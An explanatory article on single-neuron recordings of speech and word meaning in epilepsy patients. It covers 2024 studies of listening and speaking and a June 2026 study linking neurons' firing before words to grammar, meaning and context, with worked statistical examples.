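Three of the five patients also listened to words while the probes recorded 126 neurons. Of these, 37 responded to particular types of sound during listening, and only ten of them also did so before speaking. A decoder trained on one activity and tested on the other scored 0.48, no better than guessing. When one patient heard recordings of their own voice, the researchers found no overlap.

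Harvard Gazette describes these results as evidence of separate groups of neurons for speaking and listening. That is somewhat stronger than the numbers suggest. If 21% of the 126 neurons responded before speaking, as in the full sample, and 29% responded during listening, about eight should do both by chance:

126 × 0.21 × 0.29 ≈ 7.7.

The actual number was ten. So a neuron's response before speaking gave little indication of how it would respond during listening, but the two groups did not overlap less than expected by chance. The decoder's failure is better evidence of a difference, because it shows that the pattern across the neurons for a given sound differed between speaking and listening.

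There was more continuity between preparing a word and saying it. A decoder trained on activity before the word began still scored 0.76 for sounds while the person was speaking. But the overall pattern of activity changed considerably. The five combinations of neurons that best described activity before a word captured 98% of its variation, but only 12% of the variation during the word. Studies of arm movements in animals have found similar changes, which may let the brain prepare a movement without starting it too early.

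### Nine groups of words

Jamali and colleagues studied the meanings of words rather than their sounds. Their 13 participants heard an average of 131 sentences each, most of them eight words long, such as "The child bent down to smell the rose". On average, each participant heard 1,052 words, including 459 different ones. To take part, patients had to show that they could follow the material by correctly answering questions about sample sentences.

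The researchers removed very common words, such as "a" and "and", and used a computer to group the rest by their embeddings. They tried between five and 20 groups, and nine gave the clearest separation. They named the groups after the words near their centres: actions, states (such as "happy"), objects, food, animals, nature, people and family, names, and relations of space and time (such as "behind").

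Because the groups came from patterns in text, some words were grouped oddly. "Nest" and "barn" were among the animals, as Williams explains in Harvard Magazine's *How the Mind Assigns Meaning to Words*. Two members of the team therefore removed words that did not seem to belong by hand, and got similar results. The original groups were reasonable approximations to meaning, but "animal neuron" is shorthand for a neuron that responds to words that appear in similar texts to animal names.

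For each neuron, the team compared the firing for each group of words with the firing for all other words. It found a reliable difference for at least one group in 19 of the 133 neurons recorded with tungsten electrodes and 29 of the 154 recorded with Neuropixels, or 48 of 287 (17%) overall. The team corrected for testing nine groups per neuron, but with a 5% error rate for each neuron, about 14 of the 287 would pass even if none were selective. Because 48 is well above 14, chance can't explain the result as a whole, but it could account for a sizeable minority of the 48.

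Another test used invented words such as "blicket" and "florp". Of the 48 neurons tested, 27 fired differently for these than for real words. Some of the 27 were not selective for any of the nine groups, so more neurons distinguished real words from invented ones than responded to a particular kind of meaning.

### The selectivity index

A reliable difference may still be small. To measure its size, Jamali and colleagues calculated a selectivity index for each neuron:

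index = |rate for the group − rate for other words| / (rate for the group + rate for other words).

The index is 0 if the neuron fires at the same rate for both groups of words and 1 if it fires for only one group. A neuron that fires eight times a second for food words and four times a second for other words has an index of (8 − 4) / (8 + 4), or 0.33. The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts, so reversing the two rates gives the same index.

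The index averaged 0.32 for the selective neurons recorded with tungsten electrodes and 0.42 for those recorded with Neuropixels. At 0.32, one firing rate is about 1.9 times the other, and at 0.42 it is about 2.4 times. So a typical "food neuron" also fired for words unrelated to food, such as those for hats, horses and people's names, but at a different rate. Some neurons in and around the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, are far more specialised. Rey and colleagues describe them as nearly silent until a person sees the right picture.

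The index rose when the researchers kept only the words closest to the centre of each group, as would be expected if the neurons respond to meaning, because those words are more alike. Of the 19 selective neurons recorded with tungsten electrodes, 16 responded to a single group and three responded to two. The most neurons responded to actions, and the fewest to relations of space and time.

The team also found that words with similar meanings produced very slightly more similar patterns across all the neurons. Over 258,121 pairs of words, the correlation between distance in meaning and distance in the neural patterns was 0.04, so distance in meaning accounted for less than 0.2% of the variation in neural distance. The correlation was higher, 0.38, for the selective neurons when distance in meaning was instead measured by counting the steps between two words in a family tree of meanings, where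 "ducks" is closer to "eggs" than "doorbell" is.

### What 36% correct means

The word-group decoder was right 31% of the time with the tungsten recordings alone. With both kinds of recording, it was right 36% of the time, compared with 11% by guessing. It used the 43 of 48 selective neurons that had enough data. The team trained it on the words in 60% of the sentences, tested it on the rest, and repeated this 1,000 times with different random splits.

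In a sentence like "The child bent down to smell the rose", about five words remain after the most common ones are taken out. At 36%, the decoder would put about two of the five in the right group, compared with one every other sentence by guessing. If its errors are independent, it would get all five right in about one sentence in 165:

0.36⁵ ≈ 0.006.

Even a perfect set of labels would not reveal the sentence, because the 459 different words are divided into nine groups, with about 50 words per group on average. Over many sentences, someone reading the decoder's output might notice that a story had a lot to do with food or family, but they could not tell who did what to whom or which labels were wrong.

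The researchers got the 36% figure by combining neurons from different patients as if they had all been in the same brain. This is a common way to estimate how much information a larger recording might contain, but no patient had all 43 neurons recorded, so the figure does not describe what the researchers could read from any one person.

The score may also be somewhat too high, because the team appears to have identified the selective neurons using all the words, including those on which it later tested the decoder. This would have favored neurons that happened to fire more for certain test words. To test the decoder on new material, which largely avoids this problem, the team also had three patients listen to part of a story about Elvis Presley. It contained 70 different words, 42 of which had not appeared in the sentences. Using only nine neurons, a decoder trained on the sentences assigned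 the story's words to the correct groups 28% of the time.

Decoding also worked when the researchers skipped spike sorting and pooled all the spikes from each electrode, so sorting errors are unlikely to have produced the result. But because decoding worked without separating the neurons, evidence about single neurons has to come from the tests on each neuron.

### Shuffled lists, sound-alikes and surprising words

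A neuron that responds to "rain" might be responding to the word itself or to its meaning in the sentence. Seven patients therefore heard the same words in random order, in lists such as "to pirate with in bike took is one". In nine selective neurons recorded with tungsten electrodes, the average selectivity index fell from 0.34 in sentences to 0.19 in lists. In the Neuropixels recordings, it fell from 0.39 to 0.29. The neurons' overall firing rates were about the same in both conditions, so inattention probably doesn't explain the drop.

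Some decline was likely anyway, because the team had picked these neurons for their high selectivity in sentences. Neighbouring words may also have contributed. The sentences contained a new word every 341 milliseconds on average, but the researchers counted spikes over 400 milliseconds, so they counted part of the response to one word with the next. The words around "salad" are often related to food in a sentence but not in a shuffled list, so this overlap could make a neuron look more selective in sentences. The team repeated the analysis with every other word left out and found similar selectivity, but the remaining counts could still include spikes from the omitted words.

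Words that sound alike provide a different test. A listener can tell "sun" from "son" only from the sentence. If the neurons responded to sound, their firing should differ less between "sun" and "son" than between "son" and "sister". Jamali and colleagues found the opposite in 115 neurons. Firing differed more between words that sounded the same but belonged to different groups than between words that sounded different but belonged to the same group. This is good evidence against sound as the main explanation, although the surrounding words could have affected this result too. The team did not use words with one spelling and two meanings, such as "rose" the flower and "rose" the verb, because its embeddings gave both the same list of numbers.

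The last test asked whether it mattered how predictable a word was. The researchers measured this with a quantity called surprisal:

surprisal = −log(probability of the word, given the words before it).

With logarithms to base two, a word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1, and a word with a probability of one in a thousand has a surprisal of about 10. The team estimated the probabilities with a language model. The decoder identified the group correctly for 26% of the most predictable tenth of words and 10% of the most surprising tenth, which is about the same as guessing.

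The sentence may have already prepared the listener for the word's meaning. Williams told Harvard Magazine that someone who hears "The dog chased the..." will probably expect "cat". Alternatively, activity related to the earlier words may have helped the decoder, since a predictable word often belongs to the same topic as the words before it. The neurons represent the new word's meaning more clearly only in the first explanation. Oddly, both scores are below the 31% for all words in the tungsten recordings, so the difference between them is more informative than either score alone.

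### Grammar, whole sentences and a shared code

These studies recorded individual neurons, but mostly examined one word or sound at a time. The closest they came to grammar was prefixes and suffixes. The "-ed" in "chased" marks the past tense, but the team tested only whether a word had any such ending, not what the ending did in the sentence. "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat" contain the same words with the same groups of meaning, so a decoder trained on those groups could not determine which animal was chased. Elliot Murphy of the University of Texas Health Science Center told The Transmitter that it was still an open question how far findings about single neurons could explain grammar and meaning.

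Jamali and colleagues also did not know how the brain combines word meanings into the meaning of a phrase or sentence, or whether neurons elsewhere, such as in the temporal lobe, would show the same selectivity. Williams wanted to know whether the same neurons would respond to the word for "apple" in both of a bilingual person's languages, or to a picture of an apple.

It was also unclear whether speaking and listening use the same code for meaning. They seemed to involve largely different patterns of activity for speech sounds, but that need not apply to meaning, because speakers and listeners both have to know what "sun" refers to, even though only speakers have to move their mouths. The patients in the study of meaning only listened, so the researchers could not check whether a neuron that responded when a patient heard "sun" would also respond when that patient was about to say it.

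## June 2026: recording free conversation and labelling its grammar

For the June 2026 study, Cai and her colleagues recorded eight patients with epilepsy as they made up their own sentences. The three women and five men had an average age of 40. The researchers asked them about their feelings, places, health, opinions and other subjects, according to Dolan. Over 14 sessions, the patients spoke 10,460 words in 1,895 sentences, and the team isolated 579 neurons.

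NIH describes the sessions as naturally flowing conversations, though the questions made them more like interviews than chats between friends. A question about where something is, for example, tends to produce answers with words like "behind" and "near". But the patients chose their own words and grammar. Sares explains that in most language research, scientists write the sentences themselves so that they contain the feature of interest, such as different relationships between subject and object. They can then include as many examples of each kind as they need, whereas in free conversation they have to work with whatever people say.

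The recordings averaged about 41 neurons per session, 1,300 words per person and 5.5 words per sentence. At two or three words a second, speaking 1,300 words takes seven to eleven minutes. Participants in Cai and colleagues' study of local field potentials each spoke about twice as many words. But the 2026 study recorded more than twice as many neurons as the hospital's 2024 study of speaking, which recorded 272 and covered only one fold of the frontal lobe.

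The June recordings came from several regions, but Sares notes that the arrays were in different places in different patients. A difference between two regions could therefore also be a difference between two people. Each neuron's data cover only the words spoken while the team was recording it, about 750 in an average session.

### Who placed the arrays, and why

Reports in other languages, like those in English, disagree about whether the patients received the arrays for epilepsy care or for research. According to *Нейроны речи* (2026), in the Russian magazine Наука и жизнь, doctors implant electrodes to find the source of the seizures, and patients also agree to take part in experiments. In *大脑如何构建句子*, the Chinese journalist 季 (2026) writes that the research team implanted the arrays in patients who were having surgery for epilepsy monitoring. Grant's summary for the hospital mentions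 "planned surgical monitoring" but does not give the purpose of the arrays.

An earlier study that Cash co-authored suggests how both versions could be partly right. It used much the same arrangement as the Belgian study of visual consciousness. In *Travelling spindles create necessary conditions for spike-timing-dependent plasticity in humans*, Dickey, Sargsyan and colleagues (2021) recorded four epilepsy patients during sleep. Besides the larger electrodes used to locate seizures, each patient had a Utah array purely for research. The array went into tissue that the surgeons expected to remove later to reach the source of the seizures.

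None of the accounts confirms that the June patients had the same arrangement. If they did, they received the arrays during epilepsy monitoring, although the monitoring did not require them. Surgical needs, as well as the researchers' interest in language, would then have determined where the arrays could go. Dolan reports that the team chose brain areas with intact language function to reduce the risk of epilepsy affecting the results.

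### From speech to spike counts

The researchers transcribed the conversations, matched each word to the neurons' activity just before it, labelled the word, and looked for neurons whose firing varied with the labels. Transcribing free conversation involves choices that don't arise with prepared sentences, because people say "um", start again and trail off. *Automated analysis of spoken language differentiates multiple system atrophy from Parkinson's disease*, an unrelated study of free speech, used Whisper for transcription and a program called Stanza to label each word's type. Its transcripts left out fillers such as "ehm". The accounts of the June study do not name the software its team used.

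A person or program also has to decide where each sentence ends, because speech has no punctuation. "I was tired so I went home" could be one sentence of seven words or two sentences of three and four. The average of 5.5 words per sentence therefore depends partly on these decisions.

Matching words to spikes requires precise timing, because at three words a second, an error of a tenth of a second is nearly a third of a word. For some of their recordings, Jamali and colleagues shifted the session audio until it lined up with the original recording of the sentences, then checked the timing of every word by hand. A free conversation has no original recording, so researchers need some other signal that appears in both the audio and the neural recording.

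The next step is to count spikes. Suppose a patient starts to say "car" 12.4 seconds into a recording. With a half-second window, the researchers would count a neuron's spikes between 11.9 and 12.4 seconds and pair that number with "car". Because the window closes when the word begins, the sound of the patient saying "car" cannot affect the count, though the sound of the previous word can. The 2024 study of speaking used a half-second window, but the accounts of the June study do not give the length of its window.

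### Phrases inside phrases

To label the grammar, the team used two kinds of parsing. Constituency parsing divides a sentence into phrases, and those phrases into smaller ones. Take the sentence "My sister sold her old car", which at six words is close to the average length in the study. It consists of a noun phrase, "my sister", and a verb phrase, "sold her old car". Inside the verb phrase are the verb "sold" and another noun phrase, "her old car". With one pair of brackets around the whole sentence and another around each phrase, the structure looks like this:

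((My sister) (sold (her old car)))

A word's depth is the number of pairs of brackets around it. "My", "sister" and "sold" are each inside two pairs, so their depth is 2, while "her", "old" and "car" have a depth of 3. In some parsing schemes, the count starts from zero, which lowers every depth by one but doesn't affect comparisons between words. Other schemes treat "old car" as a phrase of its own, which would put "old" and "car" deeper than "her" and could change the result.

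In this example, the last three words are also the deepest. That is common in English, where the object usually follows the verb. A neuron that simply fired more towards the end of every sentence would therefore seem to follow depth. Researchers can separate the two with sentences such as "The man with the dog left":

(((The man) (with (the dog))) (left))

Here "dog" has a depth of 4, but "left", the last word, has a depth of 2. Short sentences have less room for structures like this, and the sentences averaged 5.5 words, so depth and position may be hard to tell apart. Neither Dolan nor Sares mentions whether the team corrected for a word's position.

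### Links between words

Dependency parsing does not use phrases. It links words in pairs, in which one word depends on the other. In "My sister sold her old car", "old" depends on "car" because it describes the car, and "car" depends on "sold" because it is what the sister sold. Every word except the main verb depends on exactly one other word, so a sentence of six words has five links. The full set of labels for the example is:

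| Word | Part of speech | Depth | Depends on | Type of link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| My | possessive pronoun | 2 | sister | possessor |
| sister | noun | 2 | sold | subject |
| sold | verb | 2 | – | main verb |
| her | possessive pronoun | 3 | car | possessor |
| old | adjective | 3 | car | modifier |
| car | noun | 3 | sold | direct object |

"Sister" and "car" are both nouns, but the links show that one is the subject and the other the object. The links also distinguish "The cat chased the mouse" from "The mouse chased the cat", which the word groups of the 2024 study could not do. But the subject of a sentence does not always perform the action. In "The car sold quickly", the subject is "car", although a person did the selling.

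Parsers also make mistakes, and some sentences have more than one possible structure. In "She saw the man with the telescope", either the woman or the man may have the telescope. Under the bracket system above, "telescope" has a depth of 4 if she has it and 5 if he does. The speaker knows who has the telescope, but a parser working only from the transcript may choose the wrong structure. Random errors of this kind would mostly hide a real link between a neuron and grammar, and would seldom create a false one.

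### Looking for neurons that follow the labels

Once every word has its labels and spike counts, researchers can test whether a neuron fires more or less before nouns than before other words, and whether its firing rises or falls as word depth increases. The accounts do not specify which statistical tests the team used.

Such comparisons are difficult because many neurons in the cortex fire slowly. In recordings made during sleep, Dickey and colleagues found that probable pyramidal cells, the most common type of neuron in the cortex, fired an average of 0.19 times a second. Probable interneurons, which mostly inhibit other cells, fired an average of 1.71 times a second. The rates may be different during conversation, but these show roughly how little data a single neuron can provide.

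Suppose that 150 of the 750 words in a session are nouns. The half-second windows before them add up to 75 seconds, in which a cell with the slower rate would fire about 14 times:

75 × 0.19 ≈ 14.

If spikes occur at random, a count like this typically varies by about its square root, which here is roughly four. A cell that doubled its rate before nouns would fire about 28 times, which would stand out, but one that increased its rate by a fifth would fire about 17 times, which could easily be chance. At the faster rate, the expected count is 128 and the typical variation is 11, so an increase of a fifth, or about 26 spikes, would be much easier to detect. A neuron that shows no reliable response to grammar may therefore have a weak one that the recording was too short to reveal.

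### Two uses of the same word

The team also wanted to know whether firing depended on context. Harvard Magazine gives the example of "rose" in "He picked the rose" and "He finally rose". The fixed embeddings in the 2024 study of word meanings could not separate these two uses, but contextual embeddings can.

A toy version shows how this works. Let the embedding of "rose" start as (5, 5), where the first number is high for plants and the second is high for movement. The language model then adjusts these numbers using information from the words before "rose". Suppose that "He picked the" adds 2 to the first number and takes 3 from the second, while "He finally" takes 3 from the first and adds 2 to the second:

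flower: (5 + 2, 5 − 3) = (7, 2)

verb: (5 − 3, 5 + 2) = (2, 7).

The adjustment lowered the cosine between the two uses of "rose" from 1 to 28/53, or about 0.53. If "tulip" is (8, 1), its cosine is about 0.99 with the flower and 0.39 with the verb. A real language model learns from text how large each adjustment should be.

A parser could also separate these two uses of "rose", because one is a noun and the other is a verb. But it could not separate the uses of "bank" in "He fished from the bank" and "He borrowed from the bank", because both are nouns with the same depth and the same kind of link to the words around them. Only the earlier words "fished" and "borrowed" suggest that the first is a riverbank and the second holds money. Contextual embeddings can include this difference, so they let researchers study aspects of meaning that grammatical labels leave out.

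Dolan describes the June study's contextual analysis as based on the words that come before each word. This is a limitation for research on speaking, because speakers often know some of what they will say next. Someone about to say "light" in "a light suitcase" probably already has the suitcase in mind, but a model that uses only the earlier words has just "a" as context. Its embedding for "light" may therefore lack information that was already affecting the speaker's neurons.

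### Which tools were parsers and which were language models

Reports on the study often call all these tools "AI". Grant writes that "AI language tools" labelled both the grammatical and the contextual properties of words. Dolan distinguishes the tools more clearly, comparing the programs that labelled grammar to automated grammar teachers and using the term "large language models" only for the analysis of context.

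A parser takes a sentence and returns labels that a person can check, such as "direct object" for "car", unlike the numbers in a large language model's embeddings. Many modern parsers are also neural networks, and some use a language model's embeddings as input. In this study, parsing provided the parts of speech, depths and dependency links, while the large language models provided the numbers representing each word in context.

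NIH's statement that "AI models predicted grammar, meaning, and context" refers to decoding, which requires a separate model trained on the brain recordings, whereas a parser needs only the transcript.

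## June 2026: what the neurons' firing carried

After labelling every word and counting its spikes, the team worked out how many neurons followed each feature. Dolan reports that about 9% of the 579 neurons changed their firing with a word's part of speech, 16% with its depth in the sentence and 10% with its dependency link. About 2% followed both grammar and meaning. Sares gives the same figures for part of speech and depth, while 季 gives 9.2% for part of speech. None of the accounts gives the share of neurons that followed meaning alone.

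| What the firing followed | Share of neurons | Rough number out of 579 | In an average session of 41 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 9% | 53 | 4 |
| Phrase depth | 16% | 93 | 7 |
| Dependency link | 10% | 58 | 4 |
| Both grammar and meaning | 2% | 12 | 1 |

The neuron counts are approximate because they are the rounded shares multiplied by 579. Rounding alone means the last count could be anywhere from 9 to 14.

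The first three rows add up to 35%, which would be the share of neurons that followed grammar if none followed more than one grammatical feature. Sares writes that there was very little overlap, so the true share is probably about a third. The team found no link to grammar in the other two-thirds. Some of those neurons may follow meaning or sound, some may have nothing to do with language, and some may have fired too rarely for the team to detect a weak link.

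Some neurons will also pass any test by chance. If the team accepted results that chance produces 5% of the time, about 29 of the 579 neurons would pass each test without tracking the feature being tested. The 53 part-of-speech neurons are too many to be due to chance alone, but about half of them could be false positives. With a stricter threshold of 1%, only about six would pass by chance. The accounts don't give the threshold. It matters less for depth, because 93 neurons passed that test.

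A test for depth may pick up weaker responses than a test for subjects or objects, because every word has a depth and helps to reveal a trend, while only some words are subjects or objects. The higher share for depth therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the brain devotes more neurons to it.

### What selectivity means for one neuron

On average, a noun-selective neuron fires more before nouns than before other words, but it usually fires before verbs and adjectives too. According to Наука и жизнь, some groups of neurons become active only before one class of words, such as nouns, but Dolan describes a preference, which is more plausible. In the 2024 study of listening, a typical selective neuron fired about twice as fast for one group of words as for the rest. The accounts of the June study don't include the size of the differences.

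Suppose a neuron fires an average of 8 times a second before nouns and 4 times a second before other words. In the half second before a word, it would average four spikes if the word is a noun and two if it isn't. If the spikes occur at random, the neuron will fire at least three times before 76% of nouns, but also before 32% of other words. If one word in five is a noun, only about 37% of the words preceded by three or more spikes would be nouns.

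A single burst is a poor sign that a noun is coming. But over a session with 150 nouns and 600 other words, the difference between an average of four spikes before nouns and two before other words would be more than ten times the typical error. A neuron's selectivity can therefore be statistically clear even when its firing does little to predict the next word.

Depth works differently because it is a number. A neuron might fire 3 spikes per second plus one for each level of the upcoming word's depth. It would then fire 5 per second before "sister" in "My sister sold her old car", 6 before "car" in the same sentence, and 7 before "dog" in "The man with the dog left". Another neuron might fire less as depth increases. Either neuron's rate would indicate how deeply the next word sat inside the sentence's phrases, but not which word it was. A neuron whose firing tracks dependency links might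 fire more before "sister" in "She called my sister", where it is the direct object, than in "My sister called", where it is the subject.

According to NIH, neurons' activity before a word predicted the word's properties regardless of the topic of conversation. This matters because a neuron that seemed to respond to nouns only while a patient talked about health might be responding to the topic instead. Williams told Harvard Magazine that the responses in the 2024 listening study also stayed broadly consistent when the material changed.

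Наука и жизнь reports that the researchers had expected language neurons to be more flexible in what they did, but found that the firing largely reflected sentence structure. These firing patterns may not hold up over time. The magazine adds that the brain is prone to representational drift, in which the same information gradually comes to produce a different pattern of firing. Finding out whether this happens in language would take months or years of recording.

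### Grammar neurons and meaning neurons

Most of the neurons that responded to language followed either grammar or meaning, and only about 12 followed both. Dolan, 季 and Наука и жизнь all present this as a division of labour. NIH uses the same phrase, without giving a number, for a different division between neurons that reflected basic information, including the meanings and roles of particular words, and neurons that reflected more complex information, such as how phrases combine into sentences. A neuron that follows direct objects would belong with the depth neurons in the first division and with the meaning neurons in the second.

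Whether 2% is a small overlap depends on the missing figure for meaning. If following grammar made a neuron neither more nor less likely to follow meaning, the share doing both would be the product of the two separate shares. The share for grammar is about 0.33. If 17% of the neurons followed meaning, as in the 2024 listening study, the expected overlap would be

0.33 × 0.17 ≈ 0.056,

or about 32 neurons. Finding only 12 would then be good evidence that the neurons specialise. But if 6% followed meaning, the expected overlap would be 2%, exactly what the team found, and the two kinds of response would simply be spread among the neurons at random.

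The same reasoning applies to the small overlap Sares describes between grammatical features. With 9% of neurons following part of speech and 16% following depth, only about 1.4%, or eight neurons, would follow both by chance.

Grammar and meaning are also related, because verbs often describe actions and nouns often name people or things. A neuron that fires more before verbs will tend to fire more before action words, even if it has nothing to do with meaning. This should increase the overlap, which makes an overlap of 2% more impressive, unless the team's analysis adjusted for one feature when it tested the other. Such an adjustment is sensible, but it can make neurons look more specialised by attributing each response to whichever feature fits slightly better.

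Missed responses have a similar effect. If every neuron responded to both grammar and meaning, but so weakly that the tests detected each response only half the time, a quarter of the neurons would pass both tests, a quarter would pass neither, and half would pass exactly one. Two-thirds of the neurons that passed at least one test would look specialised, although none of them were. Longer recordings would help by revealing more of the weak responses.

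The June data fit a division between grammar and meaning, but the published summaries don't show how sharp it is. Researchers dispute whether the brain generally divides language this way. In *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code*, Nastase, Zada and colleagues (2026) place the structures of language in the joint activity of many neurons.

Sares also reports little overlap between grammar neurons and neurons that followed the pitch of the spoken word. Dolan lists pitch, tone of voice and emotion among the things the study did not address. Both can be right if the team measured pitch only to rule it out as an explanation, without studying what speakers express with it.

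### How three neurons can narrow down a word

Neurons that each follow one feature can jointly carry much more. Take three invented neurons. Neuron A fires more before nouns, neuron B before direct objects and neuron C before words for family members. Each fires at 8 spikes per second before its own kind of word and at 4 before all others. Their rates before some words in two sentences would be:

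| Sentence | Next word | Neuron A: nouns | Neuron B: direct objects | Neuron C: family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| My sister sold her old car | sister | 8 | 4 | 8 |
| My sister sold her old car | sold | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| My sister sold her old car | car | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| The car woke my sister | car | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| The car woke my sister | sister | 8 | 8 | 8 |

Neuron A fires at the same rate before "sister" and "car" because both are nouns. Neuron C's rate differs between the two words, but its rate before "sister" is the same whether she sells the car or the car wakes her. Neuron B's rate differs between those two cases. All five rows have different combinations of rates, although no neuron responds to one particular word.

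The combination for "car" in the first sentence means "a noun, used as a direct object, that does not refer to family". "House" and "guitar" would also fit. More neurons, tracking other aspects of meaning, could narrow the choice. Three neurons with two rates each have at most 2³ = 8 combinations, and ten have at most 1,024. Real neurons would produce fewer, because some features nearly always occur together.

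Real neurons are also noisy. Suppose someone counts spikes for half a second and treats three or more as the high rate. With the random firing described above, they would recognise a high rate 76% of the time and a low rate 68% of the time. The chance of reading all three neurons correctly before "car" in the first sentence would be

0.76 × 0.76 × 0.68 ≈ 0.39.

With ten neurons of each kind, the counts would average 40 and 20 instead of 4 and 2, and the chance of getting all three features right would rise to about 91%. This assumes the neurons' random variations are independent, but neighbouring neurons often vary together, which makes adding more of them less useful.

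According to Dolan, the real neurons as a group accurately captured the combined grammatical and semantic features of speech. Cai told Dolan that the neurons work together "in a flexible, combinatorial way". However, the 579 neurons came from eight people, so the group may be larger than any recorded in one patient. An average session had 41 neurons, of which perhaps 14 followed some grammatical feature.

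### From firing to words, and from words to firing

In the toy example, a decoder would infer a noun used as a direct object from the firing rates 8, 8 and 4, and an encoding model would predict those rates from the word "car". NIH reports decoding, while Dolan's account of the control tests concerns encoding, and success in one does not guarantee success in the other.

Neither NIH nor any of the other accounts gives an accuracy figure for the June decoders, so we can't compare them with those in the hospital's two studies of 2024. The reported shares don't measure accuracy. The 9%, for example, is the proportion of neurons that followed part of speech, not the proportion of words a decoder got right.

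The models could tell similar phrases and words apart, which NIH takes as a sign that the neurons' firing captured the context of the sentence. How hard this was depends on the test, because choosing which of two similar phrases a patient was about to say is much easier than finding the right phrase among thousands.

### One second before the word

The accounts all give a figure of one second but differ on what happened then. Dolan writes that the predictive activity peaked about one second before the word. Grant writes that the signals emerged up to one second before it, and 季 that the neurons were already highly active by then. Activity that peaked at one second must have started earlier, so Dolan implies a longer lead than Grant does. Dolan also gives the figure while discussing context, whereas Grant applies it to all the grammatical signals. Different features may have had different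 timing.

A second is a long time in speech. If a patient says "My sister sold her old car" at an even two and a half words per second, they are halfway through "sold" one second before "car", and they have not yet begun the sentence one second before "my", "sister" or "sold".

These first words are the most informative for studying planning. If the firing before them predicts their grammar or meaning, it can't simply reflect an earlier part of the same sentence. Firing before later words might, because one part of a sentence often predicts the next. For example, a direct object is likely to follow soon after "sold", so a neuron that fires whenever a person says a verb would also tend to fire about a second before direct objects, and could seem to predict them. Comparing verbs that take an object with verbs that don't, such as "slept", would help to show whether the firing reflects the verb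 or the upcoming object.

One second is also earlier than the peaks in previous studies of speakers, none of which came more than about 400 milliseconds before the word. The patients, tasks and measurements all differed, so this comparison doesn't establish that grammar and context peak before sounds. That order would make sense, though, because speakers presumably need some idea of what they will say before they prepare the sounds. A better test would measure sounds, grammar and meaning in the same neurons as people talk.

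### What five words of context cover

Dolan reports that the neurons' firing carried information from up to five preceding words. Researchers can measure this kind of context by giving a language model only the current word, then adding preceding words one at a time and checking whether its embeddings predict the firing better. If the predictions stop improving after the fifth preceding word, the neurons appear to use five words of context.

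Five words was nearly a whole sentence in these conversations, where the average sentence had 5.5 words, though it would be a short context in most language research. In a six-word sentence, words have an average of two and a half words before them, and only the last has five. A five-word window would reach back past the start of the sentence for every other word.

The meaning of "context" depends on how the team handled that boundary. If the window stopped there, the finding is that firing depended on the sentence so far. If it continued, the context may have included the end of the patient's previous sentence or even part of the researcher's question. Dolan's phrase "the sentence context" fits the first reading better but is not conclusive.

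The limit of five may come from the data as much as from the brain. A word can have six others before it only in a sentence of at least seven words, and many of the 1,895 sentences must have been shorter. If the analysis stayed within sentences, it had much less data for testing a sixth or seventh word and could have missed a real effect.

Five words, which take about two seconds to say at normal speed, leave out much of what people usually mean by the context of a conversation. If a patient describes an old car and later says "My sister sold it last week", the listener knows that "it" is the car. A model given only "My sister sold" before "it" can't determine whether "it" means a car or a house.

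Other research suggests that the brain uses several lengths of context. Наука и жизнь compares the June result with a 2024 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, which found three kinds of response in people who were reading. One followed single words, another sequences of four words and the third sequences of six. The sequences could begin or end mid-sentence. In the Japanese brain scans of conversation, activity during speaking depended more on short contexts than activity during listening did, so a window of a few words is not surprising in people who are talking.

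Наука и жизнь describes the influence of context slightly differently from Dolan, writing that the neural activity accompanying the previous five words affected the activity preparing the next one. The analysis Dolan describes doesn't show this, because it linked firing to the preceding words in a transcript, and such a link could arise without one burst of activity causing another.

Grant goes further and writes that human neurons and large language models "process language in similar ways". A match between the neurons' firing and a language model's numbers doesn't show that, just as it didn't for the field potentials. Neurons and models also differ greatly in the length of context they use, since current language models can use many thousands of preceding words.

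### Left and right

The team found language-responsive neurons across the frontal and temporal lobes and in both hemispheres. Dolan reports that the responses were significantly stronger on the left, and Sares writes that the most strongly predictive grammar neurons were also on the left. This agrees with more than a century of evidence that the left hemisphere dominates language in most people.

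The hemispheres differed in how strongly their selective neurons responded. For example, a neuron on the left could double its firing before nouns while one on the right increased it by a quarter, and both would count as selective. The accounts don't give the share of selective neurons in each hemisphere, so it is unclear whether they were also more common on the left.

The difference between left and right, like any difference between regions in this study, may partly reflect differences between patients. There were only eight, so one or two with unusually responsive neurons could have affected the result considerably. The finding would be weak evidence on its own and is believable mainly because it fits so much earlier research.

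The neurons that followed a particular feature did not cluster neatly in one area. According to Наука и жизнь, a neuron that follows the meaning of words can be surrounded by others that follow grammar. Sares suggests that this scattering may explain why researchers have had trouble locating grammar in the brain with methods that add up the activity of large areas, and sees it as evidence against the idea that each region has a single function. The second conclusion needs some care because regions with scattered neurons could still differ in emphasis, and a few arrays in each region would not reveal a gradual change from one to the next.

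### A neuron and the signal around it

The team also compared each neuron with the local field potential at the same site. The field potentials responded to language too, but Dolan reports that the neurons were much more precise and specialised. When the field potential tracked a part of speech, the neuron beside the electrode often tracked a completely different feature. 季 also says that single neurons carry very different information from the signal around them. None of the accounts includes a figure for how often the two differed.

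Simple addition can produce such a mismatch. Imagine 100 neurons around an electrode, of which ten fire 4 more spikes per second before nouns and ten fire 4 fewer. Their combined firing doesn't change:

10 × 4 − 10 × 4 = 0.

If another five neurons each fire 2 more spikes per second before direct objects, the total rises by 10 spikes per second, and the site as a whole appears to follow direct objects. But an electrode that isolated one of these neurons would be four times as likely to record one that followed nouns as one that followed direct objects.

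Real field potentials mainly reflect the signals that neurons receive, so they are more complicated than a sum of spikes. A neuron may receive information about a word's part of speech and combine it with other inputs, so its own firing reflects something else. The mismatch could come from mixing, from the difference between what neurons receive and what they send, or from distant activity. The comparison alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

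The June results change how to read the team's earlier work on field potentials during conversation. A match between a channel and GPT-2 still shows that information about words was present near that electrode, but it doesn't reliably indicate what any particular neuron there was doing.

Researchers still don't know whether the same neurons are active in speaking and listening, a question the field potentials had left open. The June results concern neurons in people about to speak, and Cai told Dolan that language comprehension was a subject for future work.

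## What the study's controls rule out and what they leave open

A neuron that fires more before nouns may be responding to something that usually comes with nouns, such as a short pause or the word "the". The difference may also be due to chance. The June team checked several such explanations, and the published accounts describe some of the checks.

### Sound and pitch

Parts of the frontotemporal cortex process sound and others control the mouth, so a neuron there might track how a word sounds and only appear to track its grammar. If the grammar neurons were really pitch neurons, the two groups would be mostly the same, but Sares reports that they hardly overlapped.

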